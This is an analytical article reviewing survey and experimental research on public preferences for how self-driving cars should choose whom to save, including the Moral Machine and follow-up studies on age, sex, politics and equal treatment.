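Countries that are culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, also gave answers closer to American ones on the Moral Machine (a correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, because random clicking could not produce them. But the patterns don't show that each country's users represent its people. Someone in a poor country who finds an American website about self-driving cars is probably richer and better educated than most of their neighbours, and that gap may be larger than it is for users in the United States.

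### When people can choose equal treatment

Other researchers have also found a preference for the young when people are forced to choose. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* describes a driving simulation in which participants had to hit one of two people. About 90% saved a child, whether the other person was an adult or elderly, and 72% saved an adult over an elderly person.

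Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people answer when they can choose to treat lives equally. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and kept the 2,352 who passed the attention checks. Participants answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. Of these participants, 1,129 were randomly selected to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

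When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. These figures are compatible because people asked only about sex have nothing else to decide by. Someone who thinks women matter very slightly more, or who picks only because they must, will give the same answer as someone with a strong conviction. On the Moral Machine, where other attributes competed with sex, users spared women in only about 56% of choices. Both results suggest that the preference for women is widespread but very weak.

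The phrase "treat equally" might have attracted people because it doesn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans and changed the third option. The car would now decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. The published paper gives the results for sex, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report those for age and number from its supplement:

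| Question | Forced to choose | Chose "treat equally" | Chose "without considering" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In the second study, 88.8% also wanted the car to ignore fitness, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. Obeying the law was the exception among the personal features, as 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Most participants still wanted the car to save more people rather than fewer, as the bottom row of the table shows, so they were not choosing equality automatically.

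In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would decide only by structural features, such as the number of people and whether the car has to swerve. The other would also use personal features, including age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This is good evidence that people oppose using all the personal features together, but weak evidence about age alone. A participant who wanted the car to spare children but strongly objected to favoring executives would also have had to reject the second car.

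Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the website had forced users to choose between Black and white people, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray argue that the same reasoning applies to sex, age and status, and that the Moral Machine's results may show what people choose when forced to, rather than what they want programmers to build. They also think equal treatment is technically easy, since a car can ignore personal features or fail to detect them. The cost function can leave out age, but the car can still be worse at detecting children.

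Bigman and Gray's studies are limited too, because their participants came from two Western countries and Moral Machine users in other countries had different preferences. People also like to describe themselves as fair, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that those who discriminate in practice often say they believe in equality.

### The reply: wording and sliders

Awad and colleagues from the Moral Machine team responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They objected that the first two answers in Bigman and Gray's main study mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also pointed out that the more neutral wording of the second study reduced support for equality by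 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age, support fell from 77.3% to 61.1%.

The objection is fair, but it does not explain most of the result. With the new wording, a majority still wanted the car to ignore age, and more than nine in ten wanted it to ignore sex. The second study also used a different sample, a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

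Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine users who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that if millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. But that would have required nearly everyone to ignore age. As the calculation above shows, if half the users ignored age and the other half always spared the younger side, the AMCE would still be 0.49.

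Their best evidence came from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and a user who wanted the car to treat them equally could put it in the middle. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Of the users who saw the page, more than 99% (585,531) moved at least one slider.

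The final slider positions still favoured humans, more lives, the young and people who crossed legally. For sex, fitness, pedestrians and swerving, the most common position was equality. The slider results clearly contradicted the dilemma results only on status, where users had spared executives over homeless people but most often set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that users would not want a car to act on. The results were similar when they counted only the users who had moved the relevant slider.

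Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people left the age slider near the young end because they did not want to contradict their earlier choices. That may have played a part, but users contradicted their earlier choices about status, so a wish for consistency alone can't explain why they didn't do the same for age. A simpler weakness is that the middle of the slider had no label. Some users may have read it as "age is not important to me" and others as "I don't know", and neither is quite the same as wanting a rule that forbids a car to consider age.

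The dilemmas show which attributes take priority when they conflict, for example whether people still spare a child who is crossing against the light. Bigman and Gray asked about one attribute at a time, so their results don't show this, but they do show whether people want a programmer to use an attribute at all, which forced choices can't. The reply also raises the possibility that people have no settled preference, and that each method brings out a different part of an inconsistent set of views.

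### What equal treatment tells a car to do

When a car has to hit somebody, "treat them equally" could mean choosing at random, taking turns between the groups from one accident to the next, or staying on course and hitting whoever is there. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) proposes calling the common element impartiality, which means that personal features have no influence on the decision. Impartiality only rules out reasons based on those features, so the programmer still needs a rule for what the car should do.

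In Lin's case of the girl and the older woman, staying on course is impartial, but it kills both of them instead of one. Choosing at random between left, right and straight ahead is also impartial, but it kills both a third of the time. To avoid killing both, a programmer would have to make the car first discard the path with more deaths and then choose at random between the other two.

Bigman and his co-authors tested concrete rules with 102 people. The participants chose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each choice appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option. When each rule was offered, participants chose staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67%, and taking turns 61%. In earlier work by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, people had felt less outrage at cars that killed at random than at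 cars that deliberately killed members of one group. The new study suggests that people liked the impartiality of a random choice more than the randomness.

The biggest change concerned age. Participants chose an impartial rule in 90% of the choices about sex and 74% of those about status, but in only 41% of those about age, where the other 59% favoured saving the child. In Bigman and Gray's studies, that share was 22% when the alternative was to "treat equally" and 39% when it was to decide without considering age. Support for favouring the child therefore grew as the alternative became more specific.

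The size of this increase is uncertain because the three groups of participants were different and a sample of 102 has a margin of error of nearly ten points. Still, Bigman worked on all of these studies, and the newest weakens his earlier conclusion that people overwhelmingly want cars to ignore age. It supports that conclusion for sex and, to a lesser extent, status. A programmer who surveys people about age could therefore get either result, depending on how the survey describes the alternative.

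### People who reject the question

Even a third option assumes that people accept the dilemma, and many don't. An older online survey on robot ethics included a trolley problem about whether to turn a driverless train away from five people and towards one. Participants could answer yes, no or neutral, and had to give a reason or endorse someone else's. Only 37% said yes, compared with about 90% in a well-known version where a human bystander decides.

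The reasons participants gave show that much of this gap did not come from weighing five lives against one. The researchers who ran the survey read many of the answers as protest votes. Some participants said that the question had nothing to do with robot ethics, and others chose "neutral" to avoid it. One of the most popular answers was that the train should be able to stop, even though the scenario ruled this out. Participants with that view could vote yes, no or neutral, so the totals alone don't show how many "no" votes were moral objections to sacrificing one person for five. Other participants blamed the people for being on the track.

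In a separate survey where the decision-maker was a human instead of a machine, nearly half of the participants also endorsed an answer that assumed there was no dilemma, but none of them blamed the victims. The comparison is loose because the surveys had different participants and because people could see one another's reasons before they voted.

The Moral Machine did not ask users for their reasons. Users who thought, as many engineers do, that a properly built car would never face such a choice could close the page, and the researchers did not record why people left. Users who stayed and clicked at random in protest would have pulled all nine AMCEs towards zero, and nobody could tell from the data whether they were protesting or indifferent.

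## How answers vary with the age, sex and religion of the person judging

The Moral Machine's nine averages combine the answers of men and women, students and retired people, and believers and atheists. If these groups disagree, the averages depend on who visited the website, and a car's behaviour might depend on who programmed it. Awad and colleagues found that the groups differed in how strongly they held a preference, but never in its direction. Few of their users were old, so the better evidence on whether older people favour older lives comes from surveys about road safety and an experiment about ventilators.

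### How the Moral Machine compared groups

From October 2016, users who had finished a session of 13 dilemmas could fill in a survey about themselves. The researchers analysed the answers of 492,921 people who gave their age, sex, income, education, and political and religious views. For each trait, they picked two contrasting groups and calculated all nine AMCEs for both.

| Trait | First group | Second group |
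|---|---|---|
| Age | youngest quarter | oldest quarter |
| Sex | women | men |
| Religion | least religious quarter | most religious quarter |
| Politics | most conservative quarter | most progressive quarter |
| Income | under $10,000 a year | over $80,000 a year |
| Education | high school, vocational training or less | graduate degree |

For every trait except sex, the comparison leaves out people in the middle, which makes the differences look larger than they would if the sample were split in half. It also treats each trait separately, although the traits are related. For example, women in the sample were more likely to be young, so a difference between women and men could be partly due to age.

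Awad and colleagues therefore also ran a regression for each preference, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding the other five constant. For the preference for women it has this form:

probability of sparing the women = base rate + b₁ × male + b₂ × age + b₃ × income + b₄ × college + b₅ × politics + b₆ × religion + terms for the situation

"Male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, so b₁ is the difference in probability between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. "College" works the same way. The other four traits are measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, so b₂ is the change in probability for someone one standard deviation older. The situation terms include whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

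The researchers do not list the user's country among these variables. Preferences, incomes and religious belief all differ between countries, so some of the apparent effect of income or religion may be an effect of where people live. Users also always answered the survey after the dilemmas. The dilemmas can't change anyone's age, but Awad and colleagues warn that they might affect how people describe their politics or religion. Only about a fifth of users are in the analysis, but this is less of a worry because their nine AMCEs were close to those of all users.

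### No trait reversed a preference

All nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) were positive in all twelve groups, meaning that each group's average preferences ran in the same direction. The oldest quarter of respondents favoured sparing the young, men favoured sparing women, and people earning under $10,000 favoured sparing executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues concluded that differences between individuals were of theoretical interest but not essential for policymakers.

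That conclusion holds if a policymaker only wants to know which side of a single attribute people prefer. It is weaker when two attributes conflict, as when a car must hit either one child or two pensioners. Across all users, the AMCE was 0.51 for saving more people and 0.49 for saving the young. Because these values are so close, a small difference between groups could lead one to put age first and another to put the number of lives first, even though both prefer saving the young and saving more people.

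The researchers also tested only one trait at a time. They did not check, for instance, whether very religious older women reversed any preference.

### How big is the difference between men and women?

Awad and colleagues call the effects of individual traits too small to matter, because every coefficient was below 0.1. They say sex and religion had the most notable effects, and write that men were "0.06%" less inclined to spare women. Taken literally, that would mean six fewer choices in every ten thousand.

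The percent sign is almost certainly a mistake. The regression predicts a probability between 0 and 1, so a coefficient of 0.06 means six percentage points, a hundred times what the text states. The sample size also suggests a mistake. Each session has two dilemmas about sex, so the survey-takers made roughly a million such choices. Even with that many, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 percentage points between men and women, so nobody would have singled out a gap of 0.06 points as notable.

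The six-point gap between men and women is large relative to the weak overall preference for sparing women. Users spared the women in about 56% of choices, and about 70% of users were men, so the gap implies that men spared the women about 54% of the time and women did so about 60% of the time. Those shares correspond to AMCEs of roughly 0.08 and 0.20, so women's preference for sparing women was more than twice as strong as men's. Scientific American also reported that both sexes tended to sacrifice men, but men were slightly less inclined to.

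Even so, the gap makes little difference to the overall result. If half of the users had been women, the total would have been about 57% instead of 56%.

With the same correction, a coefficient "below 0.1" can mean an effect of up to ten percentage points. Four of the nine overall preferences (for fit people, women, pedestrians and staying on course) are less than ten points from an even split, so a coefficient just under 0.1 would be larger than any of them. It would be modest only compared with the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young, which are all more than 24 points from an even split.

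The figure for religion is harder to correct. According to Awad and colleagues, each standard deviation of religiosity made people "0.09%" more inclined to spare humans over pets. If that also meant nine percentage points, the gap between the most and least religious quarters would be very large. These groups are typically about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so their chances of sparing the humans would differ by more than 22 points and their AMCEs by about 0.45.

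A later calculation makes this very unlikely. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured how far apart the contrasting groups were and found that religion separated people less than age or sex did. But a difference of 0.09 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, so the only safe finding is its direction, with more religious users readier to save humans over animals. Awad and colleagues did not single out any effect of income or education.

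### Age, and who counts as old

Kim and colleagues treated each group's nine AMCEs as a point in space and calculated the distance between the two points:

distance = √(sum over the nine preferences of (AMCE in group 1 − AMCE in group 2)²)

By this measure, human answers differed most by age and sex, whereas Awad and colleagues had named sex and religion. Both can be right, because the regression coefficient for age is per standard deviation, while the distance compares the youngest quarter with the oldest. If those groups are two standard deviations apart, an age coefficient of 0.03 produces the same six-point gap as a sex coefficient of 0.06. Ranking the traits by their coefficients therefore understates how much answers differ by age.

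The distance between two groups measures how much their preferences differ overall, not which preferences differ. Two groups whose AMCEs differ by 0.12 on only one attribute are as far apart as two groups whose AMCEs differ by 0.04 on all nine. A large distance between younger and older users could therefore reflect disagreement about jaywalkers rather than about saving the young.

The bigger limitation is that the "older" group includes people in their early thirties. When Kim and colleagues applied the quartile rule to respondents aged 18 to 75, the youngest quarter were 18 to 21 and the oldest quarter were 32 to 75. Awad and colleagues also included people aged 15 to 17, so their cut-offs may have been slightly lower. Since most respondents were under 30, the comparison is between students and people who are mainly in early middle age or younger. A 35-year-old has nothing to gain from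 a car that spares pensioners. People over 65 could therefore strongly favour their own age group even though older users on average also favour the young, because there are too few people over 65 to change the average much.

### Do older people value older lives more?

In the case of the girl and the 80-year-old woman, Patrick Lin supposed that the woman herself might ask the car to spare the girl. Whether people her age tend to agree can be tested, and economists had studied a version of that question before the Moral Machine existed.

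*Are Some Lives More Valuable?* (Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2003) analyses 1,382 replies to a questionnaire sent to 2,500 randomly selected Swedes aged 18 to 65. Respondents made seven choices between pairs of road-safety projects. Each project would save between one and ten people, who were either drivers or pedestrians and belonged to one of four age groups: 5–15, 25–35, 45–55 or 65–75. Because both number and age varied, the researchers could calculate how many older lives a respondent treated as equal to one younger life. The Moral Machine's age dilemmas don't allow this calculation because both sides always have the same number of people.

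Respondents placed less value on saving a life the older the person was. *Are some lives more valuable?* (Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2008), the published version of the study, reports that they valued each remaining year of life about equally, after discounting future years by a few percent a year.

The working paper reports that older respondents valued older lives more than younger respondents did, but that the differences were "relatively minor". Its figures do not show a consistent bias. Respondents over 57 valued a 30-year-old pedestrian at 2.88 times a 70-year-old driver, while younger respondents put the ratio at 2.22, so the older group gave the 70-year-old less weight. When the pedestrian was a 10-year-old, the older group gave the 70-year-old more weight than the younger group did. This suggests that older respondents valued children's lives less in particular, and young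 adults' lives more. No respondent was over 65, so the survey could not test whether 70-year-olds favour people their own age.

Having children seems to have mattered too. Respondents with children under 18 valued a 10-year-old pedestrian 5.6 times as highly as a 70-year-old driver, a ratio that Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson report as significantly higher. Parents of young children are mostly in the middle of their lives, so researchers who recorded only age could easily mistake an effect of parenthood for an effect of age.

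Two earlier surveys, by Cropper and colleagues in 1994 and by Johannesson and Johansson in 1997, did not find that older people valued older lives more, and they found that the value placed on a life fell much more steeply with age. In the 1997 survey, saving one 30-year-old was worth as much as saving 41 people aged 70, while the ratios for the Swedish age groups in Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson's survey ranged only from 2.22 to 2.88. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspect that the method explains the difference, because the earlier surveys asked each person a single question, and someone with only one chance to say that the young should come first may take it whatever the numbers are. If they are right, the wording and number of questions affect the result far more than the respondent's age does.

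The preference for younger lives also appears outside rich countries. *Does age matter for the value of life?* (Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, 2009) reports a similar choice experiment in rural Bangladesh, among people who are unlikely to have visited the Moral Machine. The value respondents placed on a saved life fell rapidly with age, and they cared strongly about the number of years saved, not only the number of lives.

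### The last ventilator

Older people have more at stake when the question is who should get scarce medical treatment during an epidemic that mainly kills the old. In 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked American participants to make such a choice in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*.

Participants read about a doctor with one ventilator left. Staff are preparing to connect a 65-year-old, who arrived first, when a 25-year-old arrives. Whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80. The researchers told participants that some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it ignores age, and that a utilitarian would save the most years of life. Participants then said whether giving the ventilator to the younger patient would be morally acceptable.

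Older participants opposed favouring the younger patient, and Huang and colleagues interpret their opposition as self-serving. The researchers had randomly assigned some participants to do an exercise first, based on the veil of ignorance, in which people choose a rule without knowing which of those affected they will be. These participants imagined that they had an even chance of being either patient and said what they would want for themselves. The arithmetic favours the younger patient:

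| Who gets the ventilator | If you are the 65-year-old | If you are the 25-year-old | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 65-year-old | 15 more years | death at 25 | 7.5 |
| The 25-year-old | death at 65 | 55 more years | 27.5 |

Participants then answered the original moral question. In a first study with 414 people and a repeat with 1,276, the exercise increased support for saving the younger patient. The effect was greatest among older participants, who went from opposing that choice to supporting it, and the bias disappeared.

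This is the strongest evidence here that older people's judgements about age depend partly on self-interest, because a fixed belief that older people deserve equal or greater protection should not change when they imagine being somebody else. The repeat of the study also makes a chance result unlikely.

Some older participants may instead have changed their minds because the exercise spells out that one patient stands to gain 55 years and the other 15. Participants in the comparison group did not work through those consequences. An earlier experiment by Huang, Greene and Bazerman, about a self-driving car, addressed this possibility by giving the comparison group a similar calculation with unequal odds of being each person. Only even odds had the full effect, which suggests that impartiality accounted for part of it. The ventilator studies did not include that check.

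The older patient also always arrived first, so someone who objects to taking a ventilator from the person at the front of the queue would give the same answer as someone who wants to protect 65-year-olds. If older participants simply care more about queues, the initial gap between the age groups isn't evidence of how they value lives. A version in which the 25-year-old arrives first would settle this, because self-interested older people should then reject the queue, while those who believe in queues should still defend it.

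People can also favour their own group without expecting to benefit. PsyPost's *Pandemic triage scenarios offer surprising insights into explicit discrimination in moral decision-making* describes a study by Nico Gradwohl and colleagues that found in-group favouritism in hypothetical triage decisions during the pandemic. However, participants may have disliked choosing at random, which would have increased the apparent discrimination.

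### Self-interest, life stage and generation

If a good survey found that 70-year-olds care more about older lives than 25-year-olds do, there would be at least three possible explanations. Older people might want rules that protect them (self-interest). Experience, such as raising children or caring for a dying parent, might have changed their views (life stage). Or people born in the 1950s might have grown up with more respect for the old and kept it (generation).

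A single survey can't separate these, because everyone who is 70 in the same year belongs to the same generation. Two further kinds of evidence can help:

| Explanation | The same people, surveyed again decades later | After a veil-of-ignorance exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | their answers change | the age gap shrinks |
| Life stage | their answers change | the age gap remains |
| Generation | their answers stay the same | the age gap remains |

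The ventilator experiment provides the second kind of evidence and suggests self-interest, though the doubts about arithmetic and queues still apply. Another way to test for self-interest is to ask people to choose between age groups other than their own. A 70-year-old gains nothing from a rule that decides between a child and a 35-year-old. If 70-year-olds favour the younger person as much as other people do in that case, but less than others do when the choice is between a 35-year-old and a pensioner, the likely cause is self-interest or loyalty to their own age group. The Moral Machine's age dilemmas include both kinds of pair, and its data are public, so researchers could try this with the older users it does have.

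Repeated surveys are needed to tell the effects of life stage from those of generation. The Swedish researchers collected their answers in the spring of 2001, and respondents who were 40 then are about 65 now. If a new survey found that this generation had moved towards the views that 65-year-olds held in 2001, that would suggest an effect of life stage, while unchanged answers would suggest an effect of generation. But an event such as the pandemic may have changed everybody's views in the meantime. Because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth, no statistical method can separate the effects of life stage, generation and survey year without assuming something about one of them.

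If younger and older people answer differently because of their stage of life, individuals will change their minds as they age, but the public's average answer will stay roughly stable as long as its mix of ages does. If they answer differently because of their generation, the average will drift as older people die and younger ones replace them, and a car programmed with weights from a 2017 survey will slowly stop matching what the public thinks.

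## How answers vary with politics

Awad and colleagues compared the most conservative quarter of their Moral Machine survey-takers with the most progressive quarter and found that both groups leaned the same way on all nine preferences. Both favoured, for example, the young over the old, executives over homeless people, legal over illegal crossers and more lives over fewer. But experiments published in 2009 found that liberals and conservatives judged the same sacrifice differently when the victim's name or nationality changed.

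### How far apart the two groups could be

The two groups lean the same way on all four preferences, but they could still be far apart. The regression coefficients for politics, like those for the other traits, were below 0.1, or ten percentage points per standard deviation. The two quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the gap between them could be anything up to 25 points. The overall share for sparing the younger side was 75%, so the largest gap would put one group at 62% and the other at 87%. The range for saving more people would be almost the same, and for status and for lawfulness it would be 55% to 80%. Even gaps this large would leave both groups on the same side for all four preferences.

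The real gap is probably much smaller, because the researchers did not report politics as a notable influence. If no political coefficient exceeded the roughly six points for sex, the two quarters differed by at most 15 points.

"Conservative" here also means conservative relative to other visitors to the website. If those visitors lean left, the most conservative quarter of them will include many who would count as moderates in the general population.

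Besides the dilemmas themselves, seeing a summary of their choices could have influenced how users described their politics. The summary included which character they had spared most and how they compared with everyone else. Awad and colleagues randomised whether users saw it before or after the survey. A user who has just learned that they favoured executives might place themselves further to the right, or further to the left to compensate. The researchers thought the risk of such effects was low. Comparing the two groups would show whether the summary changed how people described their politics, but not whether the dilemmas did.

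### Choosing a principle to fit the victim

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people pick a moral principle to suit the conclusion they want. They contrasted consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, with deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Many people treat such principles as general rules, in which case their support for sacrificing one person to save many should not depend on who that person is.

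In the first experiment, 88 students at the University of California, Irvine, read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version the victim is Tyrone Payton, and his death saves members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he is Chip Ellsworth III, and his death saves members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to assume that Payton was Black and Ellsworth white. The students rated the act and some general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. The researchers combined the ratings into one score for consequentialism.

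Liberal students supported the sacrifice more when Ellsworth was the victim, while the more conservative students made no reliable distinction. A second experiment, with 176 students and members of the public, used a scenario in which an injured man who will die anyway is thrown off a crowded lifeboat to keep it from sinking. Only the victim's name varied, and again only the liberals distinguished between Payton and Ellsworth.

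A third experiment on politics found the reverse pattern. In it, 144 Californian students answered questions about a military attack in Iraq whose planners foresee civilian deaths but do not intend them. Conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths when American troops killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians, while liberals made no reliable distinction.

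The table converts the reported coefficients into standard deviations of the score, using their standard errors.

| Scenario | Participants | Who distinguished | Approximate difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 88 | Liberals, who accepted Ellsworth's death more | 1.0 |
| Lifeboat | 176 | Liberals, who accepted Ellsworth's death more | 0.5 |
| Iraq War | 144 | Conservatives, who accepted Iraqi deaths more | 0.6 |

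The paper probably overstates these sizeable differences. In four of its five experiments, the main result had a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect.) If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about one in nine of its significant results should fall between 0.025 and 0.05. Four out of five suggests that the samples were too small to detect the effects reliably, and small samples tend to produce significant results only when they overstate an effect. The lifeboat experiment fits this explanation because it had twice as many participants as the trolley experiment and found half the difference.

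It is also unclear whether liberals were more willing to sacrifice "Chip Ellsworth III" because of his race or his status, since the name sounds rich as well as white. In the lifeboat experiment, 79% of the members of the public who read about Ellsworth guessed that he was white, and 64% of those who read about Payton guessed that he was Black, but the researchers did not ask about class. The war scenario is similarly ambiguous because the attackers' nationality changed along with the victims'. Conservatives may have been defending their own army rather than valuing Iraqi lives less, and Uhlmann and colleagues suggest that support for the war drove the result.

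The first two experiments included few strong conservatives. The students in the trolley experiment averaged 2.57 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative). The "more conservative" results describe someone one standard deviation above that average, who may be close to the middle of the scale. These results are therefore weak evidence of how strong conservatives would answer.

In the last experiment, which was meant to change people's motives directly, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism, then judged the same military attacks. Students given the patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi deaths (4.17 versus 3.59 on a seven-point scale). They also described themselves as slightly more conservative afterwards, although the difference could easily be chance. If a few words can change how people describe their politics,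 a session of life-and-death dilemmas might too.

### Saving more lives

Participants in the trolley and lifeboat experiments could save many people by sacrificing one. Liberals and more conservative participants reacted differently to the victim's name, but politics did not reliably predict their overall willingness to accept the death in either experiment. This agrees with the Moral Machine, where both political groups wanted to save more people.

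The war scenario is the exception. Averaged over both versions, conservatives accepted civilian deaths more readily than liberals did, one of the paper's clearest results (p < 0.001). But views on an attack in a war that Republicans largely supported at the time are a poor guide to views on what a car with failed brakes should do. A programmer who concluded that conservatives care more about the number of lives would be generalising from attitudes to military force.

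The Moral Machine has data that could test this more directly. Besides the car dilemmas, its website has a "Classic" mode with three traditional trolley problems. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, includes responses to these problems from 19,720 volunteers, along with each volunteer's country and political orientation. Researchers could use this data to compare conservatives and progressives within a single country.

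### Why both sets of results can be right

Moral Machine users saw both groups of possible victims and chose between them, while participants in the trolley and lifeboat experiments saw one victim and judged whether his death was justified. Anyone choosing between two groups can see how they differ, but someone who reads only about Tyrone Payton may not notice that his name affects their answer.

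Uhlmann and colleagues tested this by giving both trolley versions to 38 students, one after the other. Liberals who started with Payton rejected the sacrifice in both versions, while those who started with Ellsworth were more accepting of it in both. Across all the students, the two scores correlated at 0.98, and everyone said that race should not count. The students apparently wanted to be consistent, but the first name they read influenced which principle they applied to both versions.

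The students were clearly consistent, but it is unclear whether their answers differed by politics. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each student's two scores as independent, giving 76 observations instead of 38. Since the two scores were almost identical, the second added hardly any information. Counting each student once would roughly halve the test statistic, making the result no longer significant. The evidence that liberals react to the name therefore comes from the two earlier experiments.

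The Moral Machine also left out race, the feature most likely to produce the effect among liberals. Uhlmann and colleagues think liberals responded to Payton's name because they care a great deal about opposing anti-Black prejudice. The website had its best chance of finding a political divide with status, since a drawing of a homeless person beside an executive might connect with American party politics in a way that a drawing of an elderly woman beside a girl does not.

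Averages can also hide a disagreement. Suppose progressives spare legal crossers 68% of the time, whether the illegal crossers are adults or children, while conservatives do so 78% of the time when the illegal crossers are adults and 58% when they are children. If both cases are equally common, both groups average 68% and have the same AMCE, although they differ by ten percentage points in each case.

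Combining countries can have the same effect. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied more users than most countries, and "conservative" does not mean the same in all of them. In this invented example, conservatives spare the younger side six points less often than progressives in both countries:

| | Conservatives | Progressives |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 78% | 84% |
| Country B | 66% | 72% |
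| Both countries together | 75% | 75% |

The gap disappears from the bottom row because three quarters of the conservatives live in country A and three quarters of the progressives live in country B. Different proportions could exaggerate or reverse the gap. The regression may not correct for this because country is not among its listed traits.

Politics may affect people's views on who should make the rule more than their views on whom it should save. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people can approve of a sacrifice without wanting a law to require it. A conservative and a progressive could likewise agree that a car should save the child but disagree about whether the state should require carmakers to program it that way. This is a reasonable guess, but the Moral Machine's political comparison and the experiments by Uhlmann and colleagues dealt only with who the victims were.

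### Age, status and social role

Many claims about how the left and right would program a car come from general theories of political psychology. The best known is moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The table separates what such theories suggest from the answers people have given.

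| Subject | Direct evidence | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Both sides favour the young in forced choices | Conservatives protect older people more |
| Status | Both sides favour executives over homeless people in forced choices | Progressives treat them more equally |
| Lawfulness | Both sides favour legal crossers | Conservatives are harsher on jaywalkers |
| Social role | None from the status comparison, which left out doctors | Either side gives priority to particular occupations |

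The theory makes no clear prediction about age. Respect for authority might make conservatives protect older people, but putting children first is also a traditional rule, and concern for the vulnerable could favour either group. Its prediction about status is clearer. Uhlmann and colleagues cite a review which found that conservatives tolerate social inequality more than liberals do, though tolerating unequal incomes is different from wanting a car to spare the richer person.

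Differences between countries don't show whether conservatives and progressives within a country answer differently. Moral Machine users in more unequal countries favoured executives more strongly, and users in a country one standard deviation higher on the rule of law spared people crossing legally 3.4 percentage points more often. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who encounter inequality every day may come to reflect it in their preferences, and this could happen to progressives as well as conservatives.

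The most direct evidence on age comes from a survey in which Uhlmann and colleagues, before running their experiments, asked 238 students which facts about a victim should influence the decision to harm someone for a greater good. Age came first, with 62% calling it relevant, followed by the victim's social closeness to the respondent (54%) and health (49%). Only 20% chose sex and 13% race. Politics did not reliably predict any of these answers. With 238 people, a correlation above about 0.13 would have been statistically significant, but there could still be a weaker link, or a stronger one outside this single Californian university. Students who called age relevant did not have to say whether the young or the old should benefit.

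Age and health are also among the first facts a triage program might use, so the survey gives some reason to doubt that left and right would split over them. But the students considered harming one person to benefit others, whereas a doctor with one ventilator decides whom to help. Someone who accepts Foot's distinction between the duty not to harm and the duty to help could call age irrelevant in the first case and still give the ventilator to the younger patient. The survey also did not ask about a patient's job or ability to pay, where political views about merit and equality would have more influence on the answers.

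## Who the programmers are and how much they decide

Programmers are younger than most workers and far more often male. Men and women differ somewhat in how strongly they hold certain preferences about whom to save, and conservatives and progressives may too. A workforce drawn mainly from one group could therefore build machines that favor that group's preferences. Whether this happens depends on how large the differences are and how much programmers' opinions affect the finished product.

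### Age, sex and politics

The United States had about 2.02 million software developers in 2024, according to Data USA's *Software developers*, and 18.6% of them were women. The developers' average age was 39.1. The median age of all American workers that year was 42.2, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*.

The difference is much larger among older workers. In State of CSS's *Demographics* (2026), an international survey of web developers, 11% of those who gave their age were 50 or over. In State of JS's *Demographics* (2025), a similar survey of JavaScript programmers, the share was 5%. Among all American workers in 2025, 23% were 55 or over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. India's developers are younger still. About two thirds of the 2.6 million Indian developers in JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* are under 30, and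 about 1% are 50 or over.

Self-driving car teams probably include few 70-year-olds, though surveys of web developers don't measure this directly. The Moral Machine can't show what difference their absence makes, because its "oldest quarter" started at about age 32 and would include the average American developer.

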